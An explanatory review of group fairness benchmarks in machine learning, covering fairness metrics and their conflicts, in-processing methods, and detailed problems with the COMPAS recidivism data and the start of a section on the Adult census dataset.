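# Benchmark datasets for group fairness in machine learning: COMPAS, the UCI tables, UTKFace and CivilComments

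## What a group fairness benchmark contains and how it is scored

Group fairness in machine learning means that some statistic of a model's predictions, such as its error rate, is equal across demographic groups. A credit model may, for example, reject creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men. Researchers have proposed hundreds of methods for reducing such differences and test them mostly on a handful of public datasets. Adult contains US census records from 1994. COMPAS contains the criminal records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and their scores from a commercial risk tool also called COMPAS. German Credit and Bank Marketing come from banks in Germany and Portugal, UTKFace and CelebA contain face photographs, and CivilComments contains online comments.

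The best-known dispute in the field is over the COMPAS tool. In 2016 ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be rated high-risk as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that black and white defendants rated high-risk were about equally likely to reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both statements were true of the same data. The reason is arithmetic and applies to every dataset above.

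### From data to a score

Each row of such a dataset contains features X, such as education and occupation; a sensitive attribute S, the recorded variable that divides people into groups; and a label Y, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. In Adult, Y is whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and S is usually sex, though a researcher may use race instead and keep the rest. A scenario is one dataset with one choice of S and Y. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) draws six scenarios from three datasets.

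Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) describe a typical run in *FFB*, an open-source benchmark. They rescale the numerical columns, turn each category into a 0/1 column, and split the rows randomly into training and test sets. They then train a small neural network to predict Y from X. For each test row, the network outputs a score between 0 and 1, which a threshold (usually 0.5) converts to a prediction Ŷ of 0 or 1. Comparing Ŷ with Y gives the accuracy, and comparing Ŷ across the values of S gives the gaps. They repeat the process with other random splits because the gaps vary between splits.

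Researchers compare a fairness method with a plain baseline, the same model trained only for accuracy. Papers often call this baseline ERM, for empirical risk minimisation. On Adult, with sex as S, Han and colleagues' baseline classified about 85% of people correctly, and the share predicted to have a high income differed by about 17 percentage points between men and women. A fairness method has to reduce that difference without losing too much accuracy.

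Their network never receives S as an input. Leaving S out does little by itself, because other features often reveal it. Adult, for example, has a column whose values include "husband" and "wife". Hardt, Price and Srebro made this objection to what they call fairness through unawareness in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). The methods below therefore use S during training, even when the finished model does not use it.

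### Three families of in-processing method

Fairness methods can edit the data before training, change the training itself (in-processing), or adjust the predictions afterwards. In-processing is the most common approach. A 2024 review by Hort and colleagues counted 212 publications on in-processing, 123 on editing the data and 56 on adjusting the predictions, as summarised in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026). Most of the in-processing methods that benchmarks compare minimise the usual prediction loss plus λ times a measure of disparity, where λ sets how much the disparity counts.

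A gap penalty uses the disparity itself as the second term of the loss. For each batch of training rows, the method computes each group's average score and adds the absolute difference. It uses scores because gradient descent requires a quantity that changes smoothly, and a count of 0/1 predictions jumps whenever a score crosses the threshold. If the averages cover only rows with Y = 1, the penalty targets true positive rates instead of selection rates. Comparing average scores can miss a gap in the predictions, though. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.45, while half of the other group scores 0.9 and half scores 0. The averages are equal and the penalty is zero, yet at a threshold of 0.5 the model selects nobody from the first group and half of the second.

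An independence penalty covers the whole distribution of scores. The usual choice is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). For a batch of n rows, it uses two n × n matrices: K holds the similarities between scores, and L holds the similarities between group memberships. A matrix H centres them by subtracting the averages, and the penalty is tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)². The penalty is large when rows with similar scores tend to belong to the same group. With a suitable similarity function, the quantity that this formula estimates is zero only if score and group are statistically independent, so the penalty would detect the dependence in the example with 0.45. The Prejudice Remover, an older method, penalises mutual information instead. *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) applies HSIC one step earlier, to the network's internal representation of each row. It separates the dimensions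 associated with S from the rest and passes only the rest to the classifier.

Adversarial methods train a second network, the adversary, to predict S from the classifier's output. The classifier's updates lower its error on Y and raise the adversary's error on S, usually by flipping the sign of the gradient from the adversary. If the adversary does no better than guessing, it can't use the output to predict S, but a stronger adversary might. Han and colleagues also found the training hard to control. The model's internal representations may also encode S. When Shkabrii and colleagues fitted a new logistic regression to the internal representations of an adversarially trained model on Adult, it recovered sex with 80% balanced accuracy, compared with 72% for the plain baseline.

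The values of λ mean nothing across families. Han and colleagues tried 0.2 to 4 for gap penalties and 50 to 1,000 for HSIC.

### The gaps

Four rates, each for a group s, are enough to define the common criteria:

- Share predicted positive: PR(s) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s)
- True positive rate: TPR(s) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = s)
- False positive rate: FPR(s) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = s)
- Positive predictive value: PPV(s) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, S = s)

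The demographic parity gap is |PR(0) − PR(1)|. The equal opportunity gap is |TPR(0) − TPR(1)|. Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced along with equal opportunity, requires both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Equal PPV is called predictive parity, the criterion Northpointe appealed to. When there are more than two groups, authors usually report the largest difference between any two.

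The "equalized odds gap" combines two differences into one number, and there is no agreed formula for doing so, so figures from two papers are comparable only if both used the same one. Take a classifier whose true positive rate is 12 points higher in one group and whose false positive rate is 4 points lower there. Shkabrii and colleagues add the sizes of the differences, which gives 16. The Python package Fairlearn takes the larger by default, which gives 12. IBM's toolkit AIF360 has an "average odds error" that averages the sizes, which gives 8, and an "average odds difference" that keeps the signs, which gives 4. The formula in Benítez-Peña and colleagues' review also keeps the signs. When the signs are kept, differences of +12 and −12 average to zero, so a classifier that badly violates equalized odds looks perfect. When contributors to Fairlearn discussed adding an average like this,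 one objected that a very low false positive rate could make up for a very high false negative rate, and advised computing the two separately, which is good advice for anyone reporting results.

The equal opportunity gap also depends on which outcome is coded as 1. Hardt and colleagues intended 1 to mean the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan, so that equal opportunity protects people who deserve the good decision. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) uses 1 for creditworthiness in German Credit but for recidivism in COMPAS. On COMPAS, the gap therefore compares groups only among people who reoffended. It reflects one of ProPublica's two complaints, that the tool rated white reoffenders as low risk more often than black ones. The other complaint, about defendants who were rated high risk and did not reoffend, requires comparing false positive rates.

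### Why the criteria conflict

A classifier might have a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 100 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with Y = 1 | 50 | 20 |
| People with Y = 0 | 50 | 80 |
| True positives | 40 | 16 |
| False positives | 10 | 16 |
| Predicted positive | 50 | 32 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The equalized odds gap is zero under every formula above. The demographic parity gap is 18 percentage points, and 80% of positive predictions are correct in group A but only 50% in group B. The classifier treats both groups the same, and these differences come from their base rates, the share with Y = 1, which is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B.

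If a group's base rate is p, the share of the group predicted positive is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. When both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the demographic parity gap is therefore the difference in base rates times (TPR − FPR). Here that is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, or 18 points. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR, and if TPR equals FPR, the prediction is independent of the label.

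This helps when reading published results. On Adult, where the base rates of men and women differ by 19.8 points, Shkabrii and colleagues report a demographic parity gap of 1.0 and an equalized odds gap of 8.3 for their method. Both gaps can be that small only if the true positive rate for women exceeds their false positive rate by no more than about 20 points. So at the 0.5 threshold, the classifier finds few of the women who earn over $50,000. The paper mentions that the method's scores on Adult cluster below 0.5. Average precision, the accuracy measure in the comparison, does not depend on the threshold and falls only from 76.7 to 72.9. The conflict is clearer with an HSIC penalty on the predictions, which cut the demographic parity gap on Adult from 19.4 points to 1.9, while the equal opportunity gap rose from 9.3 to 27.8.

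For predictive parity, Chouldechova gives the corresponding equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. To raise PPV in group B to 0.8 without changing the true positive rate, the classifier would need a false positive rate of 0.05 there, against 0.2 in group A. In the COMPAS data, the base rates are 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal PPV and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. ProPublica reported the difference in false positive rates and Northpointe reported the similar PPVs, two quantities linked by the same equation.

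Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can be both calibrated and balanced across two groups only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Calibration means that, for example, among people with a score of 0.7 in either group, 70% have Y = 1. Balance means that people with the same label get the same average score in both groups. Let p be a group's base rate, and let a and b be the average scores of its members with Y = 0 and Y = 1. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so (1 − p)a + pb = p. Balance makes a and b the same for both groups. If p differs between the groups, the only solution is a = 0 and b = 1, which is perfect prediction.

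The theorem is less bleak than it sounds, because the violations it forces can be small. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows that for any score that is calibrated over the whole population, a weighted sum of miscalibration within groups and imbalance across groups is fixed. It equals the score's mean squared error times the difference between one group's share of the people with Y = 1 and its share of those with Y = 0. In the example, group A makes up 71% of the positives and 38% of the negatives. If each prediction is replaced by the observed share of positives among people who received it (0.68 or 0.12), the mean squared error is 0.15 and the sum is about 0.05. Since the error rates are balanced, all of it comes from miscalibration. A fairness method that leaves accuracy unchanged can only redistribute the sum, and one that reduces accuracy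 increases it. Elzayn and Goldin found on benchmark data that many fairness methods mostly redistribute it. Better prediction reduces the sum, which fits an empirical finding by Bell and colleagues (2023) that several criteria can be met together if small violations are allowed. However, the terms of the sum can be positive or negative, so violations in opposite directions can cancel, and a small sum does not prove that every violation is small.

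Demographic parity also limits accuracy when groups have different base rates. Zhao and Gordon proved that the error rates of two groups sum to at least the difference in base rates minus the demographic parity gap. In CelebA, the shares of women and men labeled "attractive" differ by 40 points, so a classifier with no demographic parity gap must have error rates that sum to at least 40 points, such as 20% in each group. Hardt and colleagues objected that the criterion rules out even a perfect classifier, which would have a gap of 40 points on CelebA. They also objected that it permits a lender to choose carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as the lender approves the same share of applicants in each.

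### What was meant and what someone recorded

All these rates are computed from three columns, Ŷ, Y and S, so a gap between groups cannot show whether Y was the right thing to predict. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious, and they proved that all of them can take identical values in situations that have different causal structures and may call for different verdicts.

The label in a benchmark often differs from what the decision-maker wants to know. A judge wants to know who will commit another crime, but nobody observes that. Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism as "future arrest", which depends on the police as well as on the defendant. Rearrest is a proxy label, one that stands in for something not observed. Lenders have a related problem, called selective labels, because they learn who repays only among the applicants they approved. The sensitive attribute, S, can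 be inaccurate too. Adult's respondents reported their own race, whereas the race column in a face dataset may hold a judgement made from the photograph.

Errors like these can hide a gap between groups. Suppose that Y in the example is a diagnosis, but the classifier is meant to detect the illness itself. In each group 50 people are ill, and doctors diagnosed all 50 in group A but only 20 in group B. The other 30 count as healthy in the data, and if the classifier flags them at the same rate as everyone else with Y = 0, it detects 6 of them. Its true positive rate for the illness is then (16 + 6)/50, or 0.44, in group B, against 0.8 in group A. The equalized odds gap measured on the benchmark is zero, but the gap in detecting the illness is 36 percentage points.

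Probably the best argument for demographic parity is that it doesn't use the label Y, so a bad label cannot hide a difference between groups. Equal opportunity and equalized odds treat Y as correct, so a model that reproduces biased labels exactly gets a perfect score. But demographic parity also penalises real differences in base rates. The choice between them depends on how far one trusts the label, which requires knowing how each dataset was made.

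### How a few datasets became standard

Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, reviewed 558 articles on fairness from 2014 to mid-2021 and documented 226 datasets. The three most used were Adult (118 times), COMPAS (81) and German Credit (35). Bank Marketing appeared 19 times and CelebA 16, while more than 100 datasets appeared only once. Koch and colleagues had found in 2021 that machine learning research in general also concentrates on a few benchmark datasets. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), which covers only software engineering, lists the same top three, with 48 uses of Adult, 37 of German Credit and 30 of COMPAS.

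These benchmarks were all still in use in 2026. Elzayn and Goldin tested their mathematical identity on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and Bank Marketing, and *FairRF* (2026) uses the same four. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls Adult and COMPAS "canonical fairness benchmarks". In October, Shkabrii and colleagues tested their method on Adult, COMPAS, CelebA and UTKFace.

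The same few datasets recur partly because a fairness test needs a sensitive attribute and an outcome for the same people, in a file that anyone may download, and such files are scarce. Once a few papers have used a dataset, later papers need it too, to compare their results. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) picks German Credit partly for its popularity, citing its third-place ranking by Fabris and colleagues, but also gives substantive reasons, such as a single real-world task and a manageable number of features. Convenience is another reason for reuse. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) takes five datasets ready-made from AIF360, including Adult and COMPAS, and states that they need no further cleaning. That is too generous, since others have documented errors in both Adult and COMPAS.

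Larger collections have not replaced the older datasets so far. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) introduced FairGround, a library of 44 tabular datasets meant to widen the choice. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) uses 36 of them, including 11 versions of COMPAS, German Credit or Bank Marketing. Of the eight it leaves out, six were too large for its computations.

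## COMPAS: predicting rearrest in Broward County

ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, assembled the COMPAS data in 2016 to check a commercial risk score for racial bias. Fairness researchers then used the data to train new models to predict rearrest. Some of its known errors hardly affect the check for bias but matter a good deal for training new models.

### How ProPublica built the file

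In Broward County, most people booked into jail answer a questionnaire, and Northpointe's software turns the answers into risk scores from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The county uses the scores mainly to decide whether to release a defendant before trial.

According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, running to April 1, 2016, from the county clerk's website, and added jail records from the sheriff and prison records from the state. They linked scores to criminal records by first name, last name and date of birth. Typing errors in those fields caused wrong matches in 3.75% of a random sample of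 400 cases. At that rate, about 270 of the 7,214 rows in the most used file would pair a score with the wrong criminal record.

The label is rearrest, which ProPublica defined as a new offense that led to a jail booking within two years of the COMPAS screening. ProPublica excluded traffic tickets, some municipal violations, arrests for missing a court date, and charges for crimes that predated the screening. It took the two-year window from Northpointe's guide for practitioners. For race, it used the sheriff's office categories: black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and other.

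Papers that use "COMPAS" report different numbers of rows because ProPublica produced several files. ProPublica cut the 11,757 pretrial defendants to 10,331 by dropping people for whom it found no case and people with the last 756 ID numbers. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, could not explain why the 756 were dropped. ProPublica calculated its error rates from the two-year file, which has 7,214 rows. Its regressions use 6,172 people because they also require details of the original charge.

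### Auditing the score and training a new model

ProPublica audited COMPAS, using the tool's rating as the prediction Ŷ, and did not train a recidivism model. In the benchmark task, researchers train a model on the same rows, typically using age, sex, prior offenses and the current charge, and test how well and how evenly it predicts rearrest. *Learning Fairness-aware Relational Structures* (2020), for example, learns prediction rules from the data and treats recorded recidivism as "ground truth". Without a fairness constraint, its rules combined prior felonies with race. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) instead shifts the existing COMPAS scores separately for each group until they meet a chosen mix of fairness criteria.

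Findings about the COMPAS ratings describe Northpointe's tool in one county and don't carry over to new models trained on the data, or vice versa. The false positive rates of the COMPAS ratings differ by 21 percentage points between black and white defendants, whereas *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) found a gap of only about 2 to 3 points after averaging many models trained on the data. A paper that cites ProPublica's gap as motivation and then trains a new model still has to show that its plain baseline has a gap worth reducing.

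### ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's reply

ProPublica treated a medium or high rating as a prediction of reoffending. These are its counts, with the rates that follow from them:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, rated medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, rated low | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, rated medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |
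| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Rearrested after a low rating | 35.0% | 28.8% |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% |

ProPublica stressed the false positive and false negative rates, which both favor white defendants. The result holds even if only high ratings count as positive, with false positive rates of 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants. In a regression that controlled for age, sex, prior crimes, the current charge and later recidivism, black defendants were still 45% more likely to receive a medium or high rating.

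Northpointe disputed the analysis, first in a letter to ProPublica and then in a report by three of its researchers, Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan. The researchers calculated how often each rating was wrong. Among defendants rated medium or high, 37% of black and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest. Among those rated low, 35% of black and 29% of white defendants were arrested again. Neither difference is evidence that the tool was harsher on black defendants. Northpointe also pointed out that overall accuracy was similar for the two groups, and that ProPublica's file lacked several of the risk factors COMPAS uses.

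In ProPublica's analysis, the false positive rate is 1.91 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. Chouldechova's equation, given in the previous section, splits this ratio into three factors: 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from the higher true positive rate for black defendants, and 0.85 from their slightly higher positive predictive value, which lowers the ratio. Base rates therefore explain most of the gap. The rest arises because the cutoff labels 72% of black reoffenders high risk but only 52% of white ones.

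Northpointe's defense works when S is race, because the rating comes close to predictive parity on these data, but it fails when S is sex. ProPublica estimated that 61% of men rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women with the same rating. Northpointe sells a separate version of the test for women, which Broward County did not use.

### The 998 recidivists who should not be there

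ProPublica collected criminal records up to April 1, 2016, so it could follow a defendant for two full years only if they were screened by April 1, 2014. It applied that cutoff to people without a new arrest but kept everyone who was rearrested within two years, including people screened as late as December 2014. Barenstein found the mistake by plotting the number of defendants by screening date, separately for those with and without a new arrest. After April 1, 2014, the data include 998 people with a new arrest and none without one.

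Dropping those 998 rows gives the corrected file:

| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Rearrested within two years | 3,251 (45.1%) | 2,253 (36.2%) |
| True positives | 2,035 | 1,412 |
| False positives | 1,282 | 1,282 |
| Positive predictive value | 2,035/3,317 = 61% | 1,412/2,694 = 52% |
| False positive rate | 1,282/3,963 = 32.3% | 1,282/3,963 = 32.3% |
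| True positive rate | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 65.8% |

The correction does not affect the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people with no new arrest, because it removes none of them. The true positive rate also stays the same, because 62% of the 998 recidivists removed had medium or high ratings, almost the same share as among the other recidivists. Positive predictive value falls because the correction removes 623 true positives and no false positives. In the corrected data, nearly half of the defendants rated medium or high had no new arrest.

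ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, because the false positive rates remain 44.8% for black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. The base rates fall from 51% to 43% for black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white defendants, and the positive predictive values fall to 55% and 49%. Correcting the error slightly worsens the conflict between the two sides, because the factor that base rates contribute to the gap in false positive rates rises from 1.6 to about 1.7. Northpointe used the same faulty file in its reply and also missed the error.

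The error is more serious for a newly trained model than for a fixed rating, because the model's scores depend on the share of positives in its training data. The extra recidivists multiply the odds of rearrest in the file by 3,251/2,253, or 1.44. If their features resemble those of the other recidivists, as their ratings suggest, a model trained on ProPublica's file will give a score of 0.5 to someone whose probability of rearrest is about 0.41. At the usual threshold, it will flag too many people, which changes the number of false positives in each group.

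The correction also changes the baseline for judging accuracy. A model that predicts "no rearrest" for everybody is right 55% of the time on ProPublica's file and 64% of the time on the corrected one. The COMPAS rating, at 65.8%, is only about 2 points better than that 64%. A rating with poor accuracy at one cutoff can still be useful for ranking people, but 66% accuracy on the corrected file is weak evidence that a model predicts rearrest well.

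The screening date also leaks the outcome. In the two-year file, 99% of the people screened in the second quarter of 2014 are recidivists, as are all of those screened in the last two quarters. Any column that reveals the date, such as the date of the jail booking, lets a model identify these recidivists with near certainty. Fabris and colleagues list this leakage among the reasons that ProPublica's preprocessing is not enough.

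Researchers can fix this by keeping only rows with a screening date up to April 1, 2014, then deleting the date columns before training. Barenstein argues that a cutoff in January 2014 would be cleaner, because some people screened shortly before April were in custody for part of the two years, but it gives nearly the same recidivism rate (36.3%). The 6,172 rows in ProPublica's regressions are close in number to the corrected 6,216, but their recidivism rate is 45.5%, so they have the same problem and are not a substitute.

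Barenstein also noticed a smaller error in the age column. ProPublica calculated age as of April 2016, when it collected the data, so defendants appear roughly one to three years older than they were at screening. Age was the strongest predictor of the COMPAS rating in ProPublica's regression, and many papers use it as a feature or to group defendants.

### What arrest as a label does to the error rates

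None of these repairs turns arrests into crimes. To see what the proxy label does, let R be 1 if a person reoffends, which nobody observes, and let Y be 1 if police arrest that person. Suppose half the people in each of two groups reoffend. A classifier flags 60% of those who reoffend and 20% of those who don't, in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds exactly with respect to real offending. Police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in group A and 40% in group B. With 100 people per group, the counts are:

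| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, arrested | 40 (24 flagged) | 20 (12 flagged) |
| Reoffended, not arrested | 10 (6 flagged) | 30 (18 flagged) |
| Did not reoffend | 50 (10 flagged) | 50 (10 flagged) |
| All with Y = 0 | 60 (16 flagged) | 80 (28 flagged) |
| Measured false positive rate | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The measured false positive rates differ by 8 points although the true ones are equal, because the people with Y = 0 include reoffenders whom the police missed. The classifier flags these reoffenders at the higher rate of 0.6, and each correct flag counts as a false positive.

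In general, let r be the share who reoffend, t and f the true positive and false positive rates with respect to R, and c the probability that a reoffender is arrested. Then

measured FPR = [(1 − r)f + r(1 − c)t] / [(1 − r) + r(1 − c)] = f + w(t − f)

where w = r(1 − c)/(1 − rc) is the share of undetected reoffenders among the people with Y = 0. Here w is 1/6 in group A and 3/8 in group B. For any classifier better than chance, t exceeds f, so the measured rate is too high in both groups, and by more where police catch fewer reoffenders.

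The measured true positive rate is correct, at 0.6 in both groups, and the demographic parity gap is zero. Positive predictive value is the most distorted. Three quarters of flagged people in each group reoffend, but the measured values are 0.6 and 0.3.

These results assume that police never arrest anyone who did not reoffend and that, given reoffending and group, arrest is independent of the prediction. If both assumptions hold, true rates of reoffending are similar across groups, and police catch a larger share of black reoffenders, then label error would have made the gap that ProPublica found smaller than the real one. Heavier policing of black neighborhoods would then not explain the gap.

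A fairness method can introduce a real disparity here. Suppose it closes the measured gap by flagging fewer people in group B while keeping the true positive rate at 0.6. To bring group B's measured false positive rate down to 0.27, it has to lower the actual rate to 0.07, compared with 0.2 in group A. The benchmark then shows a perfect result, even though the classifier flags innocent people more often in group A than in group B. The plain baseline flagged them at the same rate in both groups.

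The independence assumption is probably wrong for most models in the benchmark task. Police are more likely to catch a reoffender who lives in a heavily patrolled area or whom they already know, and the number of prior arrests reflects both. A model trained on arrests gains accuracy from any feature that predicts being caught. Flagged reoffenders are therefore more likely to be arrested than unflagged ones, so the true positive rate measured from arrests is higher than the rate among all reoffenders.

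In the extreme case, police arrest flagged reoffenders first. Group A's 40 arrests then include all 30 flagged reoffenders, so its measured true positive rate is 30/40, or 0.75. In group B, all 20 arrests are of flagged people, so the rate is 1. The measured equal opportunity gap is 25 points, although the true gap is zero. The measured false positive rates fall to 0.17 and 0.25. Real data should lie between this case and independence, and the direction of the bias can differ between groups.

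Wrongful arrests also distort the true positive rate. If police arrest 5 of the 50 people in group A who did not reoffend, and the classifier flagged 1 of those 5, the group's measured rate is 25/45, or 0.56, instead of 0.6. Fabris and colleagues are therefore right in general to warn that equal true positive rates on COMPAS may be fair only in the recorded data, but the warning does not hold under the two assumptions above.

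The file has no data for estimating c. *It's COMPASlicated*, a 2021 paper by Bao, Zhou and colleagues on criminal justice benchmarks, reviews two partial remedies. Some researchers add self-reported offenses to the arrest records. Others use sensitivity analysis, which recomputes the results for a range of plausible label errors and is more practical for COMPAS. Restricting the label to violent crime does not fully solve the problem either. Some researchers have proposed this because they consider such a label less dependent on police discretion, but a study by Fogliato and others, cited in the paper, found that arrest rates for violent offenses also vary with race.

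### Missing outcomes and missing columns

A defendant in jail has little chance of being arrested for a new crime, so the data can show rearrest only for people whom a judge released or who got out later. These selective labels can create a difference in base rates. For example, two groups of 100 defendants might each have 50 people with a 60% chance of rearrest if released and 50 with a 20% chance. If everyone went free, the rate would be 40% in both groups. If judges released everyone in one group but detained 40 of the 50 riskier people in the other, the second group's rate among those released would be 16/60, or 27%. A model trained on those rows would learn a difference between the groups that was caused by the judges' decisions.

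Correcting for this requires knowing who was detained, which Fabris and colleagues note the COMPAS file does not clearly record. ProPublica subtracted time in jail and prison when it counted the two years, but it required the full two years only for people without a new arrest. It therefore removed defendants who served long sentences and were not rearrested afterward, and kept people who were quickly rearrested. The score may also affect the outcome it is used to predict. Barenstein cites Cowgill's findings that judges sometimes use COMPAS scores in bail decisions and that longer detention changes whether people reoffend.

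The follow-up period does not match the decision either. A judge deciding on pretrial release cares about what happens before the case ends, but Bao and colleagues point out that the two-year label includes arrests after the case has closed. American courts accept few reasons for pretrial detention other than preventing flight and violent crime. The usual label leaves out missed court dates and counts any misdemeanor that led to a booking. In ProPublica's counts, 736 of 6,454 people (11%) were rearrested for a violent offense, as were 20% of those COMPAS rated medium or high risk for violence. Most positives in the benchmark are therefore cases that would not justify detention.

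The missing risk factors are a bigger problem for auditing COMPAS than for benchmarking new models. The COMPAS questionnaire has over 130 questions. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), which uses COMPAS as its case study, describes a dataset of risk scores plus race, sex, age, prior counts and charge degree. When a regression on so few columns finds that race predicts the rating, part of the effect may come from answers that ProPublica never had. A new model does not need those answers, but its errors show little about a tool that uses them. Barenstein also could not tell whether an arrest in another state would appear in the data, so rearrests of people who moved away may be missing.

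Recorded race is another source of error because, as Bao and colleagues emphasize, it was entered by officials rather than reported by defendants. The sheriff's categories treat Hispanic as a race, so a defendant can't be recorded as both black and Hispanic, and there is no category for Pacific Islanders. In other criminal justice data, Lum and colleagues found that officers described the same people's race inconsistently for every group except those recorded as black. If that applies in Broward County, comparing black defendants with everyone else is safer than a comparison that depends on separating white from Hispanic defendants. *Beyond Incompatibility* merges the small Asian and Native American groups into "other", which gives a larger group but one that is hard to interpret.

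ProPublica published defendants' names and dates of birth alongside their race and criminal history, so re-identifying them is trivial, as Fabris and colleagues warn. Researchers lose nothing by removing the names and dates of birth, since no reasonable model should use them, and doing so keeps new copies of the benchmark from spreading these details further.

### The case against COMPAS as a generic benchmark

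Bao and colleagues advise against using COMPAS or similar data as a generic example for a new fairness method. Much of their argument is about measurement. Arrests are a biased label, race is recorded with errors, and features such as the number of prior arrests are also biased because they depend on where and whom the police patrol. They quote the law professor Sandra Mayson, who found as a public defender in New Orleans that she could infer little from a black man's three past arrests but a lot from a white man's. Statistical methods exist for many of these errors, but they require an estimate of how large the errors are, and here there is no reliable record of offending to calibrate them.

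Even with perfect data, they argue, a fair prediction would not guarantee a fair decision. Local officials decide which scores lead to which recommendation. Depending on the tool, a "high-risk" label can mean a predicted chance of rearrest anywhere from 10% to 42%. Cook County in Illinois recommended detention for people with the highest scores on another tool, the Public Safety Assessment, although the tool's guidelines prohibit that use. Judges then follow or ignore the recommendation. Some studies suggest that they depart from it more often for black defendants than for white ones, though it isn't clear yet whether that widens or narrows the disparity in detention. An equalized odds gap on COMPAS measures only the predictions and leaves out these decisions by officials and judges.

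Bao and colleagues also blame how machine learning papers get written. Reviewers expect a comparison on the usual datasets, so authors add COMPAS, sometimes within a week while responding to reviews. One of the group had repeatedly reviewed papers that treated a high-risk prediction as the desirable outcome only because the file codes it as 1. They want researchers to keep using criminal justice data, but to work with people who know the courts. For papers that only need to demonstrate a method, they suggest well-designed simulations.

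*Beyond Incompatibility* gives the most common answer to this criticism. It accepts the concerns and states that COMPAS has no reliable ground truth, but still uses the dataset because the paper builds on work by Kleinberg and colleagues, who based their argument on the COMPAS dispute. It presents its results as a technical comparison and disclaims any contribution to criminal justice.

COMPAS is a reasonable choice for showing that an algorithm works as designed, for example that it can trade calibration against balanced error rates. It is weaker for ranking methods against each other. In the example with groups A and B, the method that scored best on recorded arrests did worse than the baseline on actual offending. A disclaimer about real courts doesn't fix this, because the ranking depends on the label. If a paper keeps COMPAS for comparison, it should claim only that a method reduces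 a disparity in predicting recorded rearrests in this dataset.

Other researchers still draw broader conclusions from ProPublica's data. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) uses the data to argue that models such as COMPAS amplify the racial bias in the data they are given, and that fairness constraints need not reduce the kind of accuracy that matters. Critics such as Corbett-Davies and colleagues had argued that satisfying common fairness criteria reduces public safety somewhat, and that black defendants get higher scores partly because they have more prior arrests, which predict reoffending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that rearrest data are biased, so predicting rearrest less accurately does not necessarily harm society.

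That reply is correct, and the algebra above supports it, but it does not establish that the constraints can be imposed without reducing accuracy. Whether a constraint moves predictions closer to actual offending depends on how many offenders the police miss in each group, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist. For some values of c the constraint helps, but for others it creates a new disparity. They suggest that fairness tools could improve the prediction of violent crime, which is a better target, though it is still measured by arrests.

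Their claim about amplification also confuses the audit with the benchmark. They call ProPublica's file the "training dataset" of COMPAS, but it covers people whom the finished tool scored in 2013 and 2014, and Barenstein notes that the data Northpointe used to develop the tool are proprietary. A model trained on ProPublica's file may well amplify the bias in that file, but that amplification would be evidence about the new model, not about how Northpointe's tool produced its scores.

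## Adult and the newer census datasets: predicting income

The task in Adult is to predict whether an American had an income above $50,000 in the early 1990s. The US Census Bureau, which has decades of experience with surveys, collected the data. Most of the dataset's problems come from later choices about which rows to keep, which income column to use and where to set the threshold. Newer datasets from the same agency fix some of these problems.

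### From the March 1994 survey to the UCI file

Adult's rows come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly household survey used to produce the official US unemployment figures. The March survey also covers income. According to Fabris and colleagues, the March 1994 sample reached more than 70,000 households in nearly 2,000 counties, with 2,500 extra housing units to improve the figures for Hispanic people. Interviewers visited or phoned each household and typed the answers into laptops. Participation was voluntary.

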